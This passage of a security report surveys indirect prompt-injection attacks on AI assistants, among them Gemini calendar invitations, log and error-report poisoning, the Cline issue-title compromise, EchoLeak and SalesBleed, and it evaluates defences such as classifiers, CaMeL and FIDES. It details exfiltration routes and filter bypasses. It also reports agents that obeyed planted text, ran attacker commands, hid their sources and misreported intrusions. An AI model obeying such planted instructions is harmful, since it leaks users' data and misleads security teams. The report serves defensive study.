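Google had already built in some separation. A central model plans the work and hands parts of it to specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for smart-home devices. Each agent's context is private, and only the central model can start another agent. But the calendar agent's output to the central model includes event titles, so the attacker's text reached the component that can start any other agent, even though the separation worked as designed.

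In several demonstrations, the assistant read the calendar in one turn and took the harmful action in the next, only after the victim made a routine reply such as thanking it. Restricting tools only during the turn in which the assistant reads outside text would not prevent this, so the restriction has to last for the rest of the session.

Nassi and colleagues sort 14 scenarios into five classes:

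| Class | Scenarios | Highest risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive replies, spam, phishing | Very high |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | Low |
| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding calendar events | Medium |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opening windows, starting a boiler, switching lights | Critical |
| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file, locating the user, streaming video, stealing meeting details, stealing email details, a self-spreading worm | Critical |

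The researchers count all 14 attacks as demonstrated, but the paper presents phishing and the worm as extensions of others and relies on an earlier blog post for disinformation. The researchers had private individuals in mind, whereas a company would care more about the stolen meetings and emails than about the boiler.

### How the study scored risk

The ratings come from a method that Nassi and colleagues adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. Each threat gets an impact score, which is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. It also gets a likelihood score, the average of six factors rated from 0 to 3: equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time, and what the victim has to do. A higher number means an easier attack. For a typical calendar attack, the paper's description gives

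$$\frac{3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2}{6} = 2.5$$

Anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". A matrix then combines likelihood and impact into a risk rating.

The paper's headline result is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but its own list puts ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) in that range. The higher figure matches 11 out of 15, probably because the summary table lists the video attack twice, once for its calendar version and once for its email version. The term "very likely" could mislead readers more seriously than this small difference, because the score measures how easy an attack is to attempt, not how often it works.

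Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded by requiring confirmation for more sensitive actions, filtering suspicious links more strictly, and adding classifiers that look for planted instructions. It reran the original attacks and many variations internally and said its defences held.

The paper also reassesses the risk with mitigations in place and finds that no threat rates above medium. This was a paper exercise on a set of measures the researchers proposed, not a retest of Google's fixes. One measure would stop the assistant from starting other agents after it has read outside data. Another would compare what the assistant does with and without that data, and ask the user if the results differ. The researchers assume that an attacker would then need a cluster of graphics processors, expertise in AI, inside knowledge of the defences and months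 of preparation. That gives

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2}{6} \approx 1.17$$

The boundary between "unlikely" and "moderately likely" is 1.2. If one factor were one point easier, the score would be 1.33, and stolen emails, streamed video and opened windows would all return to high risk. The lower risk ratings depend heavily on the assumption that attackers would need specialised equipment and skills.

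### A second calendar attack in 2026

A later attack on Gemini gives some reason to doubt that assumption. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that on 19 January 2026 the security company Miggo described an attack through the description field of a calendar invitation. When the victim asked about their schedule, Gemini summarised their meetings, including private ones, wrote the summary into a new calendar event, and then gave the victim a harmless answer. The attacker could read the new event, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*.

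Each planted instruction was something a user might plausibly ask for, written without odd formatting or technical tricks, and Miggo argues that filters looking for suspicious patterns can't catch this. The data did not leave through a link, so better link filtering would not have helped. Google had announced its stronger confirmations the previous June, which suggests that creating a calendar event didn't count as a sensitive action. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

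The theft depended on the victim asking an ordinary question about the calendar, which most users of such an assistant will do sooner or later. Çıtak (2026), in *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites*, describes the theft as needing no user interaction, which is true only in the sense that the victim didn't have to click or approve anything.

### Text in a web request reaches Google's log assistant

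Gemini Cloud Assist helps engineers understand the logs of systems they run on Google's cloud. *The Trifecta*, by the security company Tenable, describes how the company's researchers sent a test service a web request with instructions in the User-Agent header. Google's logging system stored the header in the log. When a user pressed the button to explain that log entry, Gemini read the raw record and put the researchers' phishing link into its summary.

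The attacker needed no login, only a publicly reachable service. Tenable lists ten Google Cloud products where this could apply, including load balancers and storage. Since sending a request takes almost no effort, an attacker could have sent the same text to every public service they could find and waited for someone to ask Gemini about the logs. A general question, such as why an app was failing for some users, could also lead Gemini to the poisoned entry. The planted text was easy to miss because the interface hid the full prompt unless the user expanded it.

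Tenable demonstrated the phishing link. It also suggested, but did not demonstrate, that an attacker could tell Gemini to list a company's cloud resources or look for badly configured permissions and put the findings in a link. Gemini had the access needed to do this. Tenable's formal advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, rates the flaw as medium risk.

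Tenable reported the problem in December 2024, and Google had fixed it by early March 2025. Log summaries now show addresses as plain text instead of clickable links. This is a sound fix for phishing by click because it works however the attacker words the instructions. But the attacker's text still reaches the model, so a planted instruction might make the summary wrong.

The same research found that an attacker could also write to the victim's search history. A malicious website could make the victim's browser record searches the victim had never typed, and a version of Gemini that personalised its answers then read them as context. Google withdrew that version.

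### Logs that conceal an attack

A wrong summary can itself cause harm. Companies increasingly use language models to sort security alerts, and an intruder would want the model to overlook the intrusion. The request that attacks the server can also carry text meant to hide the attack from the model, so the intruder doesn't need a separate way to deliver that text.

Pandey and Bhujang tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, using synthetic logs. Each test condition had 120 attack records and 80 harmless ones, and the researchers planted text in the attack records. Crude orders to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack classified as harmless. Text written as if by a security administrator succeeded 68% of the time when the model had no defences.

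Summaries were easier to corrupt. Text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a false verdict, succeeded in 96% of cases. In these cases, the model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary, but almost never labelled it "benign". A monitoring program that looked only for false "benign" labels would have missed nearly all of these failures.

The paper's average attack success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 11.8% with the strongest. These averages understate the danger because they include two kinds of attack that hardly ever worked, and a real attacker would use the ones that did. However, the exact percentages don't carry over to current products because the tests used one old, small model and artificial logs.

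This attack needs no tools, private data or channel for sending data out, so an agent that complies fully with Meta's Rule of Two can still wrongly report to a security team that nothing is wrong.

### Logs that trigger a command

The danger is greater when the agent can also fix the problems it finds. Shah built 32 poisoned records of the kind a cloud engineer might inspect, such as error logs and build reports, and gave each one five times to each of eight models that had tools for running commands. The test system intercepted the commands, so none of them ran.

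When the models were told they could investigate and fix problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command word for word, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials. Six of the eight models ran at least some commands that would have let an attacker execute code. The most effective planted text looked like a normal repair note, with a reference to an invented company procedure. Cloud providers' screening tools caught almost none of it, although they detected the same text outside a log.

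Shah also gave the models ten harmless records, which helps separate the effect of the attack from a model's usual behaviour. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of those harmless trials. Claude Opus 4.6 ran them in 18% of the harmless trials and 15.6% of the poisoned ones, so the attack didn't increase its overall rate of dangerous commands, though it did copy the planted command in 8.8% of poisoned trials. Sonnet ran no dangerous commands on harmless records and never copied the planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the poisoned trials, which a count of copied commands alone would miss.

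Telling the models to report their findings and not fix anything reduced copying to 2% or less in seven of the eight, but Llama still copied in 30% of trials. A company can protect itself more reliably by giving a log-reading agent only read-only tools.

Three reports from 2026 concern real products. In one, Eye Security found that OpenClaw wrote headers from unauthenticated connections into its logs and read them when a user asked for help with a fault. The researchers planted instructions in the headers, but the agent noticed them, warned the user and took no harmful action. This is evidence that some agents resist such attacks, though it covers one set-up and one style of attack. OpenClaw's developers still treated the logging as a flaw. GitHub's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026) lists versions before 2026.2.13 as affected.

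The second case involves Grafana, a widely used program for monitoring systems and business data. CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* reports that the security company Noma, working from outside and without a login, planted instructions in Grafana's logs that made its AI assistant send data out. Noma said the attack needed no action from the user. Grafana's security chief disputed this, saying the user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the instructions, even after it had warned about them. Both sides accept that an outsider's text could reach the assistant through the logs. Grafana fixed the flaw and said it had seen no real attacks.

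The third case involves Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Each site includes a public key in its pages so that visitors' browsers can report errors, and anyone can copy the key and send a false report. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes reports made to look like Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent fetches the false report and runs the attacker's command with the developer's permissions.

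Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, found 2,388 organisations with usable keys. This figure counts organisations that would accept a false report, whether or not an agent would act on it. The attack succeeded in 85% of tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, but accounts differ on what Tenet tested. Tenet says more than 100 agents, while Pinggy, a software company, says more than 100 consenting organisations. Pinggy adds that most of the failed attacks were against agents that asked before running an unfamiliar command.

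Sentry blocked the specific text that Tenet had used and called the wider problem "not technically defensible" at the point where reports arrive. Sentry has a reasonable argument, because genuine error reports often contain code and commands. The agent's operator is better placed to stop the attack, since Sentry's connector only supplies text and the agent needs separate command-line access to run anything.

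### Issue and pull-request titles

The attacks described so far were researchers' demonstrations. An attack on Cline, a popular AI coding tool, began with a title and led to an unauthorised software release.

Cline's developers work in public on GitHub, where anyone with a free account can report a problem by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025 they added an AI agent, based on Claude, that sorted new issues and could run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that the software copied each issue's title straight into the agent's prompt (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*). Khan put an instruction in an issue title to install a software package before continuing. Installing the package ran code that the model had no chance to inspect. In a copy of the project, the agent followed the instruction every time.

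The agent's own credentials were of limited use to an attacker, but the agent shared a build cache with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who controlled the agent could put altered files in the cache. The nightly job would then load those files while holding credentials that could also publish the production version.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no substantive reply to that or several later messages. Cline removed the agent on 9 February, shortly after Khan published the details. Somebody else had already used the technique. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive. An unknown person had opened it on 28 January with an instruction in the title, apparently copied from Khan's public test project. About five minutes later they closed the issue and changed its title to "user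 error", so anyone looking through the list afterwards would have seen nothing odd.

On 17 February someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed available for about eight hours. Cline had tried to cancel its credentials the week before but deleted the wrong one. The altered version installed OpenClaw, which is legitimate software, and Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter making a point. Cline confirmed that the release was published with the exposed credential. The link to the issue title is very likely, but the evidence is less direct. It consists of the recovered issue, the timing, and signs of tampering that Khan had noticed in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February.

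Researchers have shown the same weakness with the title of a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. SecurityWeek reports that a crafted title made Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security problems, run commands and reveal credentials in its findings. A related attack on Google's Gemini CLI Action needed several comments as well as a planted title.

### What would have stopped each attack

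| Field | Who can write it | What makes the agent read it | Why a permission check passes | What would have stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar title or description | Anyone with the user's address, if settings allow | A question about the schedule | The event is in the user's own calendar | Adding events only after the user accepts; confirmation before acting on an outsider's event |
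| Email subject | Anyone with the user's address | A question about recent mail | The message is in the user's own mailbox | Confirmation before opening an app or web address |
| Name of a shared file | Anyone who can share a file with the user | A question about recent files | The sender gave the user access | Leaving out outsiders' files until the user opens them |
| User-Agent or other request text in a log | Anyone who can reach a public service | A request to explain an error or summarise logs | The engineer may read the company's logs | No live links in summaries; no tools that change anything; a human check of the raw record before closing an alert |
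| Error report | Anyone who copies the site's public key | A request to fix outstanding errors | The developer may read the project's errors | Approval before running an unfamiliar command |
| Issue or pull-request title | Anyone with a GitHub account, on a public project | Automatic, when someone opens the issue or request | The project's agent may read every issue | No command or file-writing tools; no cache shared with release jobs |

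Some measures in the last column would stop only the reported attack. For example, the calendar setting no longer helps if a user accepts a malicious invitation.

Sentry blocked particular text, but limiting what the agent can do should stay effective for longer. An issue-sorting agent that can only read files and apply labels can't install a package, whatever instructions the issue title contains. It could still apply the wrong label, but a maintainer can easily correct that.

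## Attack reports: how the data left the organisation

An attacker who plants an instruction in an email or a log can steal data only if the agent that reads it has a way to send data out. In most of the thefts researchers have demonstrated against Microsoft, Atlassian and Salesforce assistants, the model wrote private data into a web address, which a browser or tool then requested. The best-documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

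### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the demonstration worked:

1. An outsider sent an employee an email that looked like a collection of staff guides. Its instructions seemed to be meant for the employee.
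2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieved part of the email along with internal material.
3. The model followed the instructions, picked out the most sensitive information in its prompt, and wrote it into the address of an image.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the address, and the data in it, to the attacker's server by way of a Microsoft service.

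Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee never had to open the email or click on anything. But she did have to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. To make that more likely, the email covered many topics, such as leave and staff induction, and repeated its instructions under each. A search that works on chunks would treat each part as a separate candidate, so one email could match many unrelated questions.

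The attack could take anything in Copilot's prompt at that moment, including earlier chat messages and files Copilot had just fetched, but not the whole mailbox at once.

Four safeguards failed:

- A classifier that looks for planted instructions missed the email, which never mentioned Copilot or AI.
- A filter that removes outside links and images from answers recognised only some of the ways to write them.
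- The browser would load images only from a list of approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any address it received.
- Copilot normally names its sources, but the email told it not to mention the email, and it complied.

The permission check worked correctly, because the employee was allowed to read both her mail and the internal files, but no rule governed combining the two. Ravia argues that an outsider's email should not be able to direct the model to internal data.

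### Which change would have been enough

The simplest fix would have been to stop Copilot from displaying images whose addresses the model had written, so that the browser had nothing to load automatically. The attacker could still have used a link, since links in the unusual format also got past the filter, but the employee would have had to click it.

Removing the Teams service from the approved list would also have stopped the finished attack, but this fix would have been less durable because Ravia's team had already found another route through SharePoint. That route worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A better classifier might have caught this email but still missed later ones.

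Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, assess eight defences against the steps of the attack. They expect four to stop the zero-click theft: a strict browser policy, an address allow-list, human approval and a signed image proxy. With a signed proxy, the application's own server fetches every image and accepts only addresses that carry its signature, which the model cannot forge. They expect three others to fail if used alone: markers around outside text, rules on output format and monitoring of outgoing data. They based these judgements on public reports and ran no experiments.

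In their comparison, Reddy and Gujral also say that using only internal sources by default would not have stopped the theft, but in their text they say that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown outsiders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The second statement is correct, because the model can't follow instructions in an email that isn't in its prompt. But the rule would also exclude emails that employees need. The finance employee who asks about late deliveries needs both the freight supplier's emails and the company's contract. Reddy and Gujral would let her ask for outside content explicitly, which would make the attack possible again.

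Microsoft began fixing the flaw in April 2025 and finished in May. It made the changes on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral report the slightly weaker claim that there was no evidence of real attacks.

### SearchLeak and ReLeak

A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another attack that got data out of Copilot through an image. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained text for Copilot's search page, which ran it as a prompt without waiting for the user to press a key. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and wrote an email's subject line into an image address. Subject lines can be valuable because some services put security codes in them.

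A defence that treats only retrieved text as untrusted would have missed the instruction, because it arrived in the user's own search box. Copilot could have filled in the box and waited for the user to submit the search.

SearchLeak also exploited the timing of a Microsoft filter, which turned any image in an answer into harmless text but ran only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as the model wrote it, so it had already requested the image by then. The request went to Bing, which was on the approved list and has an image search that fetches addresses supplied by users. Varonis says the attack needed all three weaknesses, so fixing any one would have stopped it. Microsoft has patched the flaw.

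Aim's former research team, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot on 3 December 2026. In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) presents them as a follow-up to EchoLeak. In one, the image request again passed through Bing, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). The others used a link to a saved file and code that Copilot ran. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the code could make outside connections, even though Microsoft's documentation described them as blocked in the environment where it ran. Microsoft patched all three attacks between 17 September and 15 November, the last of them five months after Varonis published its report.

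### A web search setting that left the web open

Rovo is an assistant for Atlassian's products, including the task tracker Jira and the document system Confluence. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrates an attack in which a user uploads a file containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Following those instructions, Rovo adds the contents of tickets and documents to the attacker's web address and opens the resulting address with its own tool, without asking for approval. A user who reopens the chat later sees only normal suggestions about the tickets.

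The attack worked even when an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation. That setting removed the tool for searching the web but left the tool for opening pages. An administrator could reasonably have believed that Rovo had no web access. A more reliable check is to ask the agent to open a page on a server that the company controls and see whether a request arrives.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May. It published the details more than two months later, when Atlassian had sent a case number and thanks but had not fixed the flaw. Rovo also displayed images from URLs that the model wrote, so data could have left through image requests even without the page-opening tool.

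### Domain lookups in Agentforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's system of agents for customer records. Many companies let strangers submit enquiries through a web form that creates a record directly, so anyone can write text that an agent will later read.

Salesforce had already dealt with a leak of this kind, ForcedLeak, in 2025. Salesforce's list of approved image domains included one whose registration had expired. Willison recounts that researchers registered the domain and received customer data there. Salesforce corrected the list and added Trusted URLs, a feature that PromptArmor says replaces every unapproved address in an agent's answer with a placeholder.

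In September 2026 the security company Zenity disclosed SalesBleed, a set of weaknesses that bypassed this feature. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that instructions in a web form made an agent look up company names and deal sizes and leak them through the domain name system (DNS).

DNS translates a name such as example.com into a numerical address. The request for a name eventually reaches a server chosen by the domain's owner. If an attacker owns the domain and the model puts a deal size at the front of the name, the attacker learns the deal size from the lookup, even if the browser never loads a page. A full domain name can hold about 250 characters, enough for a company name and a price. Longer documents would take many lookups.

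Zenity told Salesforce in June, and Salesforce fixed the weakness in its address filter on 18 August. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) adds that attackers could also make the agent post phishing messages in Slack. Colleagues are likely to trust these messages because they come from a company tool.

### Closing each exit

| Exit channel | What sends the data | Reported example | Main control | How the control can fail |
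|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | The user's click | An early version of EchoLeak | Remove outside links | The filter misses an unusual format |
| Image | The browser, automatically | EchoLeak, SearchLeak | Load no image from an address the model wrote | The filter runs after the browser has sent the request |
| Web fetch | The agent's tool or code | Rovo, ReLeak | Remove the tool or limit its destinations | A setting removes one tool and leaves another |
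| Domain lookup | The computer, before it connects | SalesBleed | Remove the address before display; refuse to look up unapproved names | The rule covers page loads but not lookups |
| Email | The agent's mail tool | The essay-style example of Alice and Bob | Fix the recipients in advance; ask before sending | The message looks harmless |
| Write to a shared record | An ordinary editing tool | The 2026 theft through Gemini's calendar | Check who can read the record | No outside address appears, so address filters find nothing |

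One unsafe entry can defeat an allow-list. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both used an approved Microsoft service that fetched other addresses on request, and ForcedLeak used an expired domain that was still on the list. Approving every address under a large domain can also approve sites that an attacker controls. For example, any customer, including an attacker, can create a SharePoint site. A company should list exact addresses, check who controls each one, and remove any service that fetches other addresses on request.

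If a tool that opens web pages accepts only addresses that the user typed or a search engine returned, the model can't leak a customer's name by adding it to the end of an address. This stops the Rovo attack as PromptArmor demonstrated it, but data can still leak through the choice of address. If an attacker's website has ten pages, one for each digit, an agent can reveal a six-digit security code by opening the matching pages in order. Limiting the tool to a short list of sites that outsiders don't control is safer.

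The application should sanitise the images and links in an answer before any of it reaches the browser. If it shows answers word by word, it has to hold back each possible URL until it has checked the whole URL. It can still include pictures from the company's own files by inserting them itself. Sanitising links also helps prevent leaks through DNS lookups, because some browsers look up the domain names in a page's links before anyone clicks. When an agent runs code, no browser is involved, so the network around the code has to block both connections and DNS lookups.

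Confirmation before sending works best when the user can quickly judge the destination. Reddy and Gujral suggest asking whether Copilot may contact a named outside site. In EchoLeak, a simple version of that question would have named Microsoft Teams, and most employees would have agreed. The software would have to find the final destination inside the address and show that. For email, it should show the actual recipients and the full text, although Alice's draft to Bob would still look harmless. A safer design lets the user name the recipients before the agent reads any outside text and stops the agent from adding more.

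Writing data to a shared record, such as the calendar event in the Gemini attack or a support ticket that a customer can see, exposes the data to everyone who can read the record, even though it doesn't look like a transfer. The system has to check whether those people are allowed to read the data, as in the audience rule for group chats.

A company can also separate agents that read private data from agents that can reach the outside. The finance employee's assistant could read contracts and supplier emails with no web or mail tool, while another agent searches the web with no access to company files. The separation fails if the first agent writes the second one's search terms, because they can contain private data. Instead, the employee could write the web query herself, or ordinary software could pass on only values from a fixed list, such as a supplier's reference number. Web results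 can pass back to the first agent more freely. A web page might still mislead that agent, but it would have no way to send the contracts out.

This costs some convenience, but for many internal questions the agent never needed an exit.

### How far to trust these reports

Nearly all of these cases come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, which gives their researchers a reason to choose dramatic examples and describe the worst possible outcome. Ravia's report ends by recommending Aim's own product, and Aim gave Fortune (2025) the EchoLeak story exclusively before publication. Varonis demonstrated the theft of email titles, but its list of possible losses includes salaries and acquisition plans. Copilot could probably have reached that information too, but the demonstration didn't show it.

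The claim that EchoLeak was the first of its kind also needs qualification. Zenity points out that Johann Rehberger showed in June 2023 how an automatically loaded image could be used to steal data in an attack on a Bing assistant, and Willison had seen similar attacks on a dozen products. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks needed the user to direct the assistant to the harmful text, or could take only limited data.

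Severity ratings are not much more reliable. Varonis says that Microsoft gave SearchLeak its highest rating, "critical". Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10 (medium) because the victim had to click. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, assuming no user action was needed, although Varonis's account includes a click.

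The basic mechanisms are much better established than the ratings, because Microsoft and Salesforce changed their products in response. The Rovo case has weaker support because the evidence consists of PromptArmor's account and screenshots, and Atlassian had neither confirmed nor disputed the details when PromptArmor published them. None of the reports shows how often such attacks fail or how many products resisted them.

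The cases above were demonstrations, and none is known to have involved theft from a real customer. Incident databases can obscure this. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) covers flaws in Microsoft's and Salesforce's agents that leaked data through public forms, and says they "were exploited in practice". But it credits their discovery to a security company, and its summary is AI-generated, so the entry is poor evidence that a criminal used them.

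The lack of known victims is more reassuring when someone could have noticed an attack. EchoLeak's requests passed through Microsoft's own Teams service, so Microsoft may have had records to search. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft has also said ReLeak affected no customers. A Rovo user would have seen nothing wrong in the chat, and few companies examine individual domain lookups. To find out whether its agents have leaked data, a company needs a record of every outside address they contact or write into an answer, along with the text they had read beforehand.

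## Tests of defences against instructions hidden in retrieved text

Closing exit channels limits what an attacker gains after a model has obeyed planted text. A company can also try to stop the model from obeying, or build the agent so that obeying achieves little. In practice, treating retrieved text as untrusted means one or more of these measures, listed roughly from weakest to strongest:

- marking the text in the prompt, so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request
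- screening it with a classifier before the model reads it
- training the model to ignore instructions that arrive as data
- designing the system so that retrieved text cannot trigger a consequential action, such as a payment or an outgoing email

Marking, screening and training all depend on a model judging text correctly, whereas system design relies on ordinary software to apply a rule. This is much like a permission check, except that the rule must cover where text came from as well as who may read it.

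### Marking, screening and training

Marking takes the fewest resources of these defences. Spotlighting sets trusted text apart with special delimiters and tells the model to pay more attention to it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved text to keep the model focused on the request.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed when the text it retrieved contained planted instructions. Without a defence, it completed 60.9%. Spotlighting, which marks the retrieved text, raised this to 66.2%, and repeating the user's request raised it to 69.9%. Repetition helped most in the office tasks, where completion rose from 50.2% to 76.5%. Spotlighting therefore seems to help the model stay on task, and it adds only a few tokens.

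Screening the retrieved text with a classifier had the opposite effect. GPT-4o completed only 32.0% of the tasks, probably because the classifier also blocked text that the tasks needed. Some failures in every condition were due to the benchmark. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted instructions have replaced the bill's contents, so no defence could have enabled the agent to complete the task.

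A typical classifier is a small language model trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. It checks text before it reaches the main model, and the system withholds any text the classifier flags. It is easy to add to an existing product because the main model doesn't have to change. However, the classifier has little information about the user's task. A note requiring staff to log every rescheduled meeting could be a genuine company rule or an attack, and the wording may be the same in both cases.

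StruQ and Meta SecAlign are two published methods that train a model to distinguish the user's instructions from those planted in retrieved text. The training examples include planted instructions, generated partly with simple rules and partly with automated search, and the model is trained to keep working on the user's task when it encounters them. The Meta SecAlign paper reports an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks.

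### When the attacker knows the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could revise their text until it worked. Some of the defences target planted instructions, and others target users who try to get forbidden answers from a model. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but in the new tests attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

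| Defence against planted instructions | Type | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Marking | Above 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% of the cases tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| MELON | Comparing two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

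The two marking methods had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The MELON defence runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the retrieved text probably caused it. Data Sentinel checks whether retrieved text distracts a model from repeating a secret word. Attackers got past it every time and made the protected model do a task it wasn't assigned, with over 80% accuracy.

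The rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defence's original test procedure. Unlike a freight supplier sending one email, the attackers also had large computing budgets and, in the tests of classifiers, could see the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. These advantages were reasonable for testing whether a defence could be broken at all, but they mean the rates in the table are not the chance that a single attack on a company succeeds.

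The study also included a competition with more than 500 human participants. They found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the participants succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so an individual participant would have done worse.

Nasr and colleagues call detectors "useful—but limited". Detectors are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attacks, but the study's attacks got past even combinations of several detectors.

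None of the 12 defences works by restricting the actions an agent can take. Five of the study's 14 researchers had helped to develop CaMeL, a defence that does, so they had some stake in how the two kinds compare. However, the researchers checked every successful attack by hand, and their evidence consists of working examples that others can inspect.

Adaptive attacks can be weaker than fixed ones. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, recorded a 34.7% success rate against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 50.4% for a fixed set of attacks. A low success rate for an adaptive attack may therefore mean that the attack was weak.

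### Plans that retrieved text cannot rewrite

In 2023 Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, which divides an agent's work between two language models. One model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a second model that has no tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) names CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES as systems that follow the pattern.

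*CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend CaMeL, describes how the original works:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fixes which tools the agent will call and how data will pass between them.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, the second model extracts it. The interpreter stores the result in a variable, and the planning model never sees the contents.
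4. Each variable carries labels that record where its value came from and who may read it.
5. Before every tool call, a policy written in code examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and either allows or denies it.

The program protects the choice of steps, and the labels protect the values those steps use. An agent needs both, because an attacker who can't add a step may still be able to change a value in an existing one.

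*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible defence whose planner chooses its next step after each tool result, as an ordinary agent does. If a tool returns an email, FIDES gives the planner the trusted fields and replaces the untrusted ones with variable names. The planner can pass a variable to another tool without reading its contents. If it reads them, FIDES marks the whole conversation as untrusted from then on, and the policy may block later actions.

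When a system combines two pieces of data, the result can be no more trustworthy, and no more widely readable, than its parts. For items $x$ and $y$:

$$\text{readers}(x,y) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

$$\text{writers}(x,y) = \text{writers}(x) \cup \text{writers}(y)$$

FIDES then applies two main rules. A consequential action may go ahead only if no untrusted text influenced it, and data may go only to people allowed to read it. The second rule extends the audience rule for group chats to every channel that sends data. Developers can relax the first rule for particular arguments. For example, they might require a trusted recipient for a message but let its text depend on a web page.

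### A calendar title that names another recipient

Suppose an employee asks her assistant to email today's schedule to her manager. A stranger has sent her an invitation whose title tells the assistant to use an outside address instead. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) explain fixed plans with a similar request, but without the hostile title, in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

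An ordinary agent reads the title before it decides where to send the email, so the title can influence that decision. If the model follows the instruction in the title, the agent sends the schedule to the stranger.

CaMeL's planner receives only the employee's request. It writes a program that reads today's calendar, has the second model format the entries, and emails the result to the manager. The second model reads the hostile title and may follow it, but it can only return text. The interpreter puts that text in the body of the email and takes the manager's address from the program, which the planner wrote before anything read the calendar.

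The title can still change what the manager reads. It could make the second model leave out a meeting, invent one or add a misleading link. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that both fixed plans and programs like CaMeL's have this limit.

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the schedule to whoever organised the three o'clock meeting. The steps are still fixed, but the address has to come from the calendar, and the stranger may have supplied it. A fixed plan alone would send the email. If the system also labels data by source, the address is marked as untrusted, and a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the call. The assistant could then show the employee the address and ask whether to use it.

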